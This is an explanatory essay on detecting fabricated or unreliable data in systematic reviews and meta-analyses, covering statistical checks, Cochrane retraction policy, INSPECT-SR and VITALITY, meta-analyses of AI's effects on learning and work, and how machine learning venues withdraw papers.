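Some invented numbers are arithmetically impossible. If 20 patients each give a whole-number rating, the ratings add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, and a reported mean of 3.47 can't be right. Nick Brown and James Heathers popularised this check and called it the GRIM test. It can't catch errors in means reported to two decimal places once a group reaches 100 people, because every such value is then possible. Standard deviations also have limits. If the 20 ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5 and average 1.2, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.9. A typing error can also produce an impossible number, so the next step is to ask the authors.

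Randomised trials offer another check, because they usually include a table comparing the groups' characteristics, such as age and weight, before treatment. If the randomisation was genuine, any differences are due to chance, and their P values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. People who invent data often make the groups too similar. If a trial compared ten unrelated characteristics, the probability of every P value being above 0.8 by chance would be about one in ten million. Real characteristics are often related (taller patients tend to be heavier) and published figures are rounded, so the true probability is usually higher.

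The anaesthetist John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, has used such checks for years. In 2021 he reported on 526 trials submitted to the journal. He judged that 73 contained false data and that 43 were "zombies", his word for trials with so much false data that they were worthless. His success depended heavily on whether he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, in which he could look for copied rows or repeating patterns:

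| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 44% | 26% |
| Without it | 373 | 2% | 1% |

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) gives the 26% as the share of all submitted trials that were problematic, but that figure covers only trials with individual data. The journal did not request spreadsheets at random, so 26% may be too high for submissions in general. The 1% is almost certainly too low, because it covers trials that Carlisle could judge only from their summaries.

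### Ivermectin

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several meta-analyses found that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, greatly reduced deaths from the disease. One of the trials behind this result was described in a 2020 Egyptian preprint, which reported a dramatic fall in mortality. Meta-analysts could pool the trial's results using only the preprint's summary tables.

In 2021 Jack Lawrence, then a medical student in London, obtained the trial's patient spreadsheet. Brown examined it and reported that at least 79 records appeared to be copies of other patients' records. Some patients listed as dead had died before the trial's stated start date. Neither problem was visible in the averages and totals the meta-analysts had used. The preprint server withdrew the paper.

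*The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes an ivermectin meta-analysis that no longer found lower mortality after two publications were removed. Wilkinson and colleagues write that later high-quality trials appear to show little or no benefit.

*The lesson of ivermectin* (Lawrence et al., 2021) argued that meta-analyses based on summary data alone are inherently unreliable, and that reviewers should ask for individual patient data. Asking for it would probably have exposed the problems in the Egyptian trial. But the rule is hard to apply to older literature, because authors retire or lose files, and patients' consent forms may not allow sharing. A review that excluded every trial without individual patient data could lose most of its genuine evidence.

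### The steps for a reviewer

Put together, the current advice comes to roughly this procedure:

1. Look up every included study in the Retraction Watch database, which is free to use, and search for expressions of concern. The latter are harder to find because databases don't index all of them.
2. Assess the trustworthiness of every eligible study, including those with unremarkable results.
3. Write to the authors about anything unexplained, and request individual data if possible.
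4. Exclude retracted studies and those with serious problems. Set aside studies whose problems are still unresolved.
5. Rerun the analysis and report both estimates, naming the studies that were removed and the reasons.

Cochrane has adopted most of this as policy. It requires reviewers to list retracted studies as excluded and to report that they checked for them. Reviewers may list studies with an expression of concern as "awaiting classification" until the journal decides.

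A study is harder to handle when a journal retracts it after the review has come out. Under Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies*, the editors immediately add a warning note to the review. The review's authors work out how much of the data came from retracted studies and rerun the analysis without those studies. They look for changes in the direction or size of the main effects, check whether any new estimate falls outside the original confidence interval, and reassess how certain the evidence is. An editor then decides whether a note is enough or the review itself should be retracted.

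The guidance sets no numerical threshold for retracting a review because the people who drafted it couldn't agree on one. Some thought a review should be retracted if 15% of its data came from a retracted study. Some wanted more than 50%, and others thought that including retracted data would rarely justify retraction on its own.

Cochrane also tells reviewers to disregard the reason for a retraction, because publishers may leave reasons out of the notice, for instance on legal advice. Excluding a retracted trial whose data are sound makes the estimate less precise. But reviewers can't reliably tell harmless retractions from serious ones when notices are incomplete, and even including a plagiarised trial with accurate numbers may count the same patients twice. Reporting the estimates with and without retracted trials at least lets readers see how much excluding them changes the result.

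Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* describes two reviews that Cochrane used to test the procedure. One, on antioxidants for reduced fertility, included seven studies that had since been retracted and two with expressions of concern. All nine will be removed from the analysis at the next update. The other, on antiestrogens for women with polycystic ovary syndrome, included four retracted studies, and its authors found that removing them would not change the overall findings.

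### INSPECT-SR

Reviewers need a different method for trials that no journal has retracted. Risk-of-bias tools, which Cochrane reviews have long used, ask whether a trial was designed and run well, and they assume that it took place as described. INSPECT-SR asks whether that assumption is safe. Wilkinson and colleagues started with 76 possible checks, then surveyed experts and held a series of meetings to reduce them to 21, in four groups:

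- **Notices after publication (3 checks).** The reviewer looks for retractions and expressions of concern, including on other papers by the same team.
- **Conduct and transparency (5 checks).** These cover ethical approval, registration, and whether the team could plausibly have recruited so many patients with the resources it describes.
- **Text and figures (2 checks).** The reviewer looks for copied text or tables and for manipulated images.
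- **Results (11 checks).** These include impossible means, implausible baseline data, numbers of patients that don't add up, and treatment effects too large to believe.

The reviewer records no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns for each of the four groups. The overall verdict should normally be at least as severe as the worst of these. There is no formula for turning answers into verdicts, but a retraction is usually enough for "serious concerns", and the reviewer can stop as soon as the evidence justifies that verdict. Two people should assess each trial independently and then agree on a judgment. They exclude trials with serious concerns and run the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns.

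The tool's first users needed a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that speed, two people each assessing 30 trials would spend a total of 45 hours. Of the 40 users who gave feedback, 28 said they would use the tool again.

False alarms are a bigger worry. If 5% of trials were fabricated, and a check flagged all of those and 20% of the honest ones, about four in five flagged trials would be honest. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, 2024) applied a longer list of checks to 95 trials from Cochrane reviews and raised concerns about the authenticity of around a third. The checks were often hard to perform, and the assessors may have been too sceptical. An earlier tool by Weibel and colleagues led to the exclusion of more than 40% of the studies in one Cochrane review.

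INSPECT-SR's error rate is hard to measure because doing so would require a list of trials known to be fake. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retracted trials as that list, since journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. They also say that the tool does not test for fraud, because an honest but fatal mistake can look the same. A reviewer can exclude the trial without knowing whether the cause was fraud or error.

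### How much do retracted studies change the results?

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, carried out the largest test, known as VITALITY. They found 1,330 retracted randomised trials and traced the papers that cited them. Of these trials, 312 had been pooled in 4,095 meta-analyses, from 847 systematic reviews. The team managed to reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly, and then reran each one without the retracted trials. These are the shares that changed, adjusted for the fact that many meta-analyses had trials or reviews in common:

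| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 15.7% |

One of the worst cases was a meta-analysis comparing the anti-nausea drugs droperidol and granisetron. Across all 19 trials, nausea was 36% more common with droperidol, a statistically significant difference. Removing the retracted trials left only three, in which nausea was 6% less common with droperidol, with a confidence interval from 33% less to 33% more.

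Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021), in *What difference might retractions make?*, reached a less alarming conclusion. They found 229 meta-analyses, published between 2013 and 2016, that cited a retracted study, many only as background. They recalculated 50 that had pooled a retracted study's results and concluded that the overall damage to knowledge was "contained". According to Cochrane's guidance, 96% of the new estimates were within the original 95% confidence interval. Estimates tended to fall slightly if the study had been retracted over its data or results, and to rise slightly otherwise.

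Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Suppose a meta-analysis finds an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, so that P is 0.046. Without the retracted trial, the effect is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.105, and P rises to 0.09. VITALITY would count this as a change in significance. In Fanelli's comparison, the new estimate is well inside the old interval of 0.004 to 0.396. Neither measure is ideal. A trivial change in the results can move P across 0.05, but the new estimate can easily stay inside the old interval, because both estimates share most of their data and the interval may be wide enough to include both a useful effect and no effect.

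The samples also differ. VITALITY covered only randomised trials in health and counted every affected meta-analysis in a review, while Fanelli's team drew on all fields and took one meta-analysis from each paper. VITALITY's count included subgroups, which are often small, and meta-analyses with few studies were the most likely to change. Retracted trials also cluster, since one team may publish many on the same drug. About 15% of VITALITY's meta-analyses contained at least two retracted trials, and one contained 37.

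VITALITY's most alarming category, the 3.9%, covers 218 meta-analyses, including those left with no trials after retractions. Every trial had been retracted in 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, so these could account for most of the 218. Losing all the evidence on a question is serious, but it is different from finding that the effect runs the other way. VITALITY also found 157 guideline documents that used the reviews behind these 218 meta-analyses, but the guideline it lists for the comparison of droperidol with granisetron did not use the distorted result.

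These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted study. According to Retraction Watch, Cochrane found that just under 1% of its 9,500 reviews had included one. VITALITY is therefore weak evidence that retractions make medical reviews in general unreliable, though neither its percentages nor Cochrane's cover fabricated trials that haven't been retracted. VITALITY is much stronger evidence that a review with a known retraction should be rerun, since about one in five of the affected meta-analyses changed direction or significance.

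Dropping an entire study can also remove valid data. Fanelli and colleagues describe a large clinical trial with falsified data that significantly altered the results of 10 of the 22 meta-analyses that included it. The fabrication came from a single site in China, and the trial still showed a significant benefit after all the Chinese data were excluded. If investigators can isolate the false data, a reviewer could report a third estimate that keeps the rest of the trial.

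### Retracted papers that people keep using

Reviewers often miss retractions that have already been announced. In VITALITY, 38% of the reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. In Fanelli's sample, 156 of the 229 meta-analyses cited a paper that had been retracted at least a year earlier, and only 21 explicitly excluded the study because of the retraction.

The other 62% of VITALITY's reviews came out before the first retraction, so no search could have helped them. They would have needed a correction afterwards, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. Emailing authors has limited effect. In *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a project that notified authors that their articles,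 88 in total, had cited retracted papers. It got 44 replies and 11 corrections.

Retracted papers also end up in the text used to train language models. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training these models, contains about 12,200 of them. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. Gracia also found that 53% of a separate random sample of 397 retracted papers had received at least one citation a year or more after retraction. The median was one such citation, and one paper had 637. Some of these citations may criticise the retracted paper, so the 53% doesn't show how often anyone still relies on the results. An AI model also did nearly all the reading and classification in this study, with little human checking.

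### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as by making one option the default, without forbidding any option or changing prices much. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 articles on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43. Critics soon raised two objections.

Eleven of the articles in the sample were by Brian Wansink, alone or with co-authors. Cornell University, where he studied eating behaviour, concluded in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. Journals had retracted more than a dozen of his papers. His record does not prove that all 11 articles were wrong, or that he invented any of their data. But INSPECT-SR's check on a team's other papers would have raised the question, and the meta-analysts could have reported an estimate without those articles.

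That estimate would probably have been similar, because the 11 articles made up about 5% of the total. A random-effects analysis gives articles roughly equal weight when studies differ a lot. With equal weights, removing the 11 would lower the overall estimate only from 0.43 to 0.40, even if their average effect were as high as 1.0.

The other objection, publication bias, made far more difference. Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data with RoBMA, which averages over many models of publication bias. The estimate fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14, and they concluded that no evidence remained for an average effect. They added that the effects varied so much that some nudges might still work.

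Mertens and colleagues replied that they had already warned about publication bias in their paper. They had estimated an effect of about 0.3 if selection was moderate and less than 0.1 if it was severe. They accepted that bias was a concern, but put more weight on the differences between interventions and on finding out when nudges work.

The choice between 0.43 and 0.04 depends heavily on the statistical model, and corrections are least dependable when effects vary this much. Better evidence comes from a complete set of trials. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the records of two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials, the nudges increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The two groups tested somewhat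 different nudges, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication. Their result supports cutting the published average substantially, but not to zero.

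## What have these methods found in studies of how AI affects people?

Experiments on whether AI helps people learn, write code or persuade others compare groups of participants, so they have ordinary effect sizes and standard errors, and the tests for publication bias apply to them directly. In four of the five current meta-analyses below, less precise studies reported significantly larger effects. Three of those four teams played this down for the poor reason that trim-and-fill added no missing studies. The two best-known failures in this literature, a retracted meta-analysis and a disowned preprint, had other causes, and a publication-bias test would not have exposed either.

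### Wang and Fan's meta-analysis of ChatGPT

On 6 May 2025, the Springer Nature journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University. It covered 51 studies that compared students who used ChatGPT with students who didn't. Wang and Fan reported an effect of 0.867 on learning performance, which is large by convention, and smaller effects on students' perceptions of their learning (0.456) and on higher-order thinking (0.457). They suggested that governments could introduce policies to bring ChatGPT into education. The paper attracted nearly half a million readers and more than 500 citations, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

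GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026) describes an early criticism by the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who complained on LinkedIn that Wang and Fan had not assessed the quality of the 51 studies. He also pointed out that 33 of them had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. Publication bias can greatly inflate the average effect reported by studies this small. With 35 students in each group, the standard error is about 0.24. If ChatGPT had no effect and journals published only significant benefits, studies of that size would report an average effect of 0.56.

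Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, reanalysed the same data within six days. They found substantial publication bias and an adjusted effect of 0.37, according to Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*. That figure is compatible with "no evidence" in the title if the estimate is so uncertain that the data hardly favour an effect over no effect.

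The reanalysis relied on the numbers that Wang and Fan had taken from the 51 studies, and critics soon disputed those numbers. The preprint *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reports many errors in how they extracted the data. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) summarises a critique by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, who found that Wang and Fan gave inconsistent numbers of included studies, weighted the studies wrongly and overstated the effects. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic also found that the headline figure of 0.867 did not match the paper's forest plot, the chart of each study's effect and the pooled result.

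These are faults of measurement. Wrong weights alone can badly distort an average, as with the three invented drug trials in the first section. A reader can find such errors by redoing the calculation from the original articles. A publication-bias correction does not fix errors in the extracted numbers, so if those numbers were wrong, the adjusted figure of 0.37 is unreliable too.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. In the notice, which the publisher has since reworded, the editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and a loss of confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The editor credited Ingebrigtsen and Lukic with first raising the concerns and said Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. The editor did not specify the discrepancies, accuse anyone of misconduct, or comment on whether ChatGPT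 helps students learn.

Commentators went further, with criticisms that are not in the retraction notice. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, told a reporter that the underlying research did not support the findings at all. He doubted that researchers could have completed enough rigorous studies since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Tuomi thought that Wang and Fan had combined incompatible studies, with different kinds of students and teaching methods. Both may well be right, but whether a meta-analyst copied numbers correctly from the 51 studies is a separate question from whether those studies were good. The retraction removes one estimate of ChatGPT's effect but does not settle what the effect is.

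Wang and Fan's paper may not be unusual. Strohmaier and colleagues cite O'Neill's audit of 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education, which found serious problems in all of them.

### The MIT preprint on AI and scientific discovery

In November 2024, an economics PhD student at MIT released a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Researchers soon discussed the result widely, although no journal had published it.

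MIT disowned the preprint on 16 May 2025, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It had conducted a confidential review but did not disclose the outcome, citing privacy law and its own policy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT did not say publicly whether the student had invented the data, so outsiders don't know exactly why the result is unusable.

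No journal could retract the paper because none had published it. MIT contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the student had submitted it, and arXiv, the server that hosted the preprint. MIT understood that only authors can request a withdrawal from arXiv, and it had directed the student to do so. The student had not done so by the time of MIT's statement, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. A meta-analyst who searched only for journal retractions would have missed these efforts to withdraw it.

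A publication-bias test could not have caught the problem, because such tests compare many studies and this was a single preprint. The preprint would have looked like excellent evidence in a meta-analysis, since a fixed-effect analysis gives a two-group trial with 1,018 people as much weight as about 15 trials with 35 people per group.

Checks for impossible averages or copied records might have worked, but only if the data were carelessly made and somebody outside the project could see them. MIT's first complaint was about where the data came from, and a spreadsheet can be internally consistent without coming from a real company. It would have been useful to ask which company it was, who there had approved the study, and whether that person would confirm it. INSPECT-SR includes similar checks for medical trials. The preprint didn't name the company, so an ordinary reader couldn't have checked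 with it.

### Five current meta-analyses

Other teams have pooled studies of AI's effects on several kinds of work and learning:

- Strohmaier and colleagues cover generative AI in mathematics teaching, and update their analysis every two months.
- Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, cover AI coding assistants.
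- Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification*, separate students' knowledge and skills from their participation with others and from their autonomy, which includes motivation and confidence.
- Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, compare language models with human persuaders. Their studies stop at models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
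- Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use AI agents to find and analyse experiments in which people work with generative AI.

Positive numbers in the table favour AI. In the last row, the comparison is with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Outcome | Source | Effect sizes | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Egger's test (P) | Added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
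| Mathematics learning | Strohmaier and colleagues | 74 | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.72) | RoBMA instead | RoBMA instead |
| Programming productivity | Maier and colleagues | 16 | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) | <0.001 | 0 |
| Learning to program | Maier and colleagues | 11 | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) | 0.585 | 0 |
| Students' knowledge and skills | Huang and colleagues | 123 | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.87) | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Students' participation | Huang and colleagues | 11 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.06) | 0.804 | 0 |
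| Students' autonomy | Huang and colleagues | 54 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Persuasion, AI against people | Hölbling and colleagues | 12 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) | 0.018 | 0 |
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | <0.001 | 0 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 0.098 | 0 |

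The mathematics team made the most thorough check for publication bias, using a newer version of RoBMA that allows for several effects from one study. The Bayes factor for publication bias was 0.36, so the data were nearly three times as likely under the models without bias. This is weak evidence, and it leaves a 27% probability of bias. Averaging over all the models lowered the effect only from 0.52 to 0.50. The evidence for an effect is strong, but the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72. It reaches zero because the models with no effect keep 4% of the probability, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end.

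A literature without publication bias can still overstate an effect. Only 20 of the 37 mathematics studies assigned students or classes at random. The 12 that randomised individual students give an estimate of 0.35, though the evidence that study design affects the estimate is inconclusive. The average also combines different uses of AI. The estimate is 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 in the four studies where it replaced one.

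Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of science and technology subjects in which the effect was only 0.076 after correction for publication bias. They suggest that their narrower subject and their rules for including studies may explain the difference, but they have not tested this.

In their latest update, they dropped a study that had used another group's data without proper acknowledgement. Someone had alerted them to it, and they wrote to both groups before deciding. A test on effect sizes would be unlikely to flag such a paper, because its numbers may be accurate.

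### When Egger's test and trim-and-fill disagree

The other four teams ran both Egger's test and trim-and-fill on eight effects. Egger's test was significant for five of them, but trim-and-fill added no studies to any of the eight.

Three teams took the second result as reassurance about the first. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. Maier and colleagues inferred that nobody had systematically suppressed null results, and that the asymmetry could reflect real differences between studies. Huang and colleagues wrote that the asymmetry did not threaten their core conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues were more careful, warning that finding no missing studies "cannot fully resolve that concern".

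Vaccaro's team is right, because the two methods test for different patterns. Egger's test checks whether effects grow as studies get less precise. Trim-and-fill uses the standard errors only to find the centre of the funnel, then checks whether the effects extend further on one side of it than on the other. A set of studies can therefore fail Egger's test badly and still pass trim-and-fill.

Suppose ten studies have standard errors rising from 0.05 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01, and their effects, in the same order, are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The less precise the study, the larger its effect. Egger's intercept is 11, more than 20 times its standard error. The random-effects average is 0.42, and the effects spread about equally far on either side of it, so trim-and-fill adds no studies. With a fixed-effect average, the centre would be 0.24 and trim-and-fill would add five studies.

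Heterogeneity causes this conflict. When results vary widely between studies, a random-effects analysis weights the studies almost equally, so the small ones pull the pooled estimate towards their own results and no longer look lopsided around it. In the five AI effects with significant asymmetry, heterogeneity accounts for between 76% and 99% of the variation in results. Trim-and-fill can also fail when studies are selected for statistical significance, as in the earlier worked example.

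A result of "no studies added" therefore does not show that the risk of publication bias is low. Egger's test can't prove publication bias either, so the asymmetry still needs an explanation. Comparing the studies themselves gives better evidence about its cause.

### What else could explain the asymmetry?

The funnel plot's asymmetry for programming studies has a plausible explanation other than publication bias. The estimated gain in productivity is 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, while professional programmers must work with old code and colleagues. If the laboratory studies are also less precise, this difference would make the funnel plot asymmetric even if every study had been published. The difference supports Maier and colleagues' reading far better than trim-and-fill does.

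Publication bias is still possible, since a small laboratory experiment is also easier to abandon than a study of thousands of projects. Study quality may also matter. Studies with a lower risk of bias in their design gave an estimate of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, although this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). Sixteen effect sizes are too few to separate the three explanations. A company estimating how much its programmers will gain should give more weight to the workplace results than to the average of 0.33.

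The results on learning to program passed both tests, but their average is still misleading. Students who had learned with AI had an advantage of 0.76 in studies that also let them use it in the exam, but the estimate was −0.06 where the exam excluded AI. The overall effect of 0.14 mixes what students had learned with what the tool could do for them, a problem that searching for missing studies would not reveal.

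Huang and colleagues' results for autonomy look more worrying. The average effect was 1.04 in studies with up to 50 students, 0.59 in those with 51 to 100, and 0.47 in larger ones. The team infers that AI fosters autonomy best in small, well-structured programmes. They may be right, but selective publication would produce a similar pattern. If AI had no effect on autonomy and journals published only significant benefits, studies with 40, 75 and 150 students would report average effects of about 0.74, 0.54 and 0.38.

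The results for knowledge and skills are harder to attribute to publication bias. Studies with more than 100 students still averaged an effect of 0.64. Under the same extreme assumptions, a useless tool would average at most 0.47 in studies of that size. Publication bias alone therefore probably can't account for the whole effect, though weak study designs might account for some of it.

Huang and colleagues also relied on the fail-safe N, which was 4,583 for knowledge and skills against a threshold of 625. This adds little, because a treatment with no effect can easily pass that test. They also adapted their inclusion criteria partly from Wang and Fan, whose paper had not yet been retracted. The criteria may be sound, but a retraction gives later teams a reason to recheck borrowed methods as well as numbers.

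In the persuasion studies, the asymmetry may come largely from one small experiment where the AI tailored its arguments to each person and the effect was unusually high. With only 12 effect sizes from seven studies, one such result matters a lot. The direction of any publication bias is also unclear. A study is publishable whether it finds AI or people more persuasive, so an average near zero could hide selection in both directions.

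The asymmetry for people working with AI rests on 1,955 effect sizes, and in a set that large, the arithmetical link between effects and standard errors could account for some of it. But Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, so any selection by journals would carry over into their analysis. The gain of 0.53 over people working alone may therefore be too high. Their other finding, that people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone, is less vulnerable, because if journals prefer experiments in which the combination does best, the true shortfall is larger than 0.35. However, only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and they may not be typical.

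Extraction errors are a separate risk for this analysis, because AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They also had an AI model from another developer check the numbers from 30 papers, and it found no errors. Even if that model missed nothing, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers, or roughly 40 of the 420.

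## How does machine learning correct or withdraw a wrong result?

The leading machine learning conferences rarely retract papers. They reject papers for misconduct before publication, sometimes a hundred at a time, but usually leave it to authors to correct or withdraw published ones. Other people's corrections appear in later papers, blog posts and revised benchmarks, and the original paper's page often doesn't mention them. A meta-analyst who checks only for retraction notices will therefore miss many known errors.

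### What the retraction records show

Two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), publish the proceedings of many computer science conferences. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared them with eight other publishers, using 46,087 retractions that the Retraction Watch database lists for 1997 to early 2026. Here are five of the ten:

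| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 publications | Commonest reason | Median time to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | Results or conclusions (92%) | 480 days |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | Misconduct (44%) | 41 days |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | Third-party involvement (22%) | 558 days |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.8 | Concerns about data (35%) | 1,568 days |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | Compromised peer review (98%) | 189 days |

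Of ACM's 354 retractions, 347 date from a single quarter of 2021, when it retracted two entire conference proceedings. Its overall retraction rate looks ordinary only because of that quarter. The other seven retractions, among roughly 626,000 publications, amount to about one in 90,000. None of the 354 was attributed to plagiarism or misconduct, and the earliest dates from 2020, although ACM's digital library opened in 1997.

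Oppenlaender considers three explanations for ACM's low number of retractions. ACM's authors might misbehave less, ACM might detect less misconduct, or it might decline to retract papers that other publishers would retract. It is hard to believe that ACM's authors behave better, because IEEE covers similar fields, draws on many of the same authors and has retracted thousands of papers. Oppenlaender favours the third explanation, since ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Retraction records alone can't settle the question. ACM also moves the works it removes to a private "dark archive", so outsiders can't count them.

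IEEE retracts far more papers, and does so quickly, but 9,526 of its notices (94%) give little or no information about the cause. A meta-analyst who finds one therefore usually learns that the paper was retracted but not whether its numbers were wrong. Oppenlaender describes IEEE's reasons as among the most diverse of the ten publishers, but by Oppenlaender's own measure they are the second most concentrated, after ACM's.

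A low retraction count doesn't show that a literature is sound, because a paper is retracted only if somebody notices a problem and the publisher acts on it. Imagine two publishers that have each printed 100 papers with invented data. One detects 50 of them and retracts 40. The other detects ten and retracts one. The second has far fewer retractions, but 99 of its invented papers remain in the literature, compared with 60 from the first. A high retraction rate can also partly reflect how hard a publisher looks for problems. Hindawi's rate is 80 times Elsevier's, partly because its new owner, Wiley, searched for papers produced by paper mills.

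The comparison's ten publishers also don't include the most relevant conferences. NeurIPS and ICLR publish their own papers, and ICML publishes through the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). Their rules are therefore the best guide to how they handle errors.

### Who can withdraw a published paper?

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the clearest rules. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow the authors or the editors-in-chief to retract a paper, and an honest error that makes the findings wrong is sufficient grounds. The paper stays online, marked as retracted, with a notice and its full revision history. Authors list smaller corrections in a "Post-Publication Changes" section at the end of the paper.

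On the preprint server arXiv, the person who controls an article's entry, normally one of its authors, starts the withdrawal. According to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, that person must give a specific reason, which readers can see. The server then creates a new version with no full text, but older versions remain available under a banner stating that the current one has been withdrawn. Journal publication or a planned update is not enough reason for arXiv to accept a withdrawal. Because the process depends on the author, MIT had to ask arXiv to act on the preprint the university had disowned.

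Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, along with the comments explaining them, in a dataset called *WithdrarXiv*.

Under its 2025 policy on language models, NeurIPS can investigate a breach of its code of conduct at any time, even after the conference, and "revoke the paper's publication status". One example of a breach is using references from a language model without checking that they exist. NeurIPS may also share a paper's submission and review records with sister organisations after publication. The policy doesn't describe what a reader would see on the page of a revoked paper. It covers misconduct and carelessness, so it probably wouldn't apply to an honest mistake in an experiment.

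At ICML, authors are usually responsible for the first step. ICML's 2022 rules required an author who found a significant error before publication to tell the programme chairs, then correct or retract the paper. In 2025, authors could still retract an accepted paper after the deadline for final versions. After the proceedings are published, PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* lets anyone with a GitHub account propose a fix for an obvious typo in a paper's listing, but a change to the paper itself needs the permission of the volume's editor. The page gives no procedure for retraction. GitHub keeps a history of the changes, but a reader who only downloads the paper is unlikely to look there.

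ICLR hosts its papers and reviews on the public website OpenReview and lets outsiders comment during the review process. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that few people see these comments and that they have little influence. They describe a case in which a member of their team commented that a paper submitted to ICLR 2025 had suppressed contradictory evidence. By their account, the area chair (who oversees the reviews of a group of papers) rejected the paper, but somebody overruled that decision and the conference gave the paper a spotlight.

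Schaeffer and colleagues also write that nothing can compel researchers to withdraw a badly flawed conference paper. The NeurIPS clause is an exception, at least in theory. They have better support for saying that voluntary withdrawal after acceptance is culturally abnormal in machine learning, even when researchers admit a mistake.

Withdrawal before acceptance is common, and readers can infer much less from it. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026, or 26%, according to the organisers' review of the process. ACM also lets conference editors force the withdrawal of an accepted paper before publication if its authors broke the rules on registration or attendance. An analyst therefore has to find out why a paper was withdrawn before excluding its result from a meta-analysis.

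### Invented references

Conferences have recently acted most forcefully against references to papers that don't exist. Language models sometimes produce such references when used to help write a paper, and checking whether a reference exists is much easier than checking an experiment.

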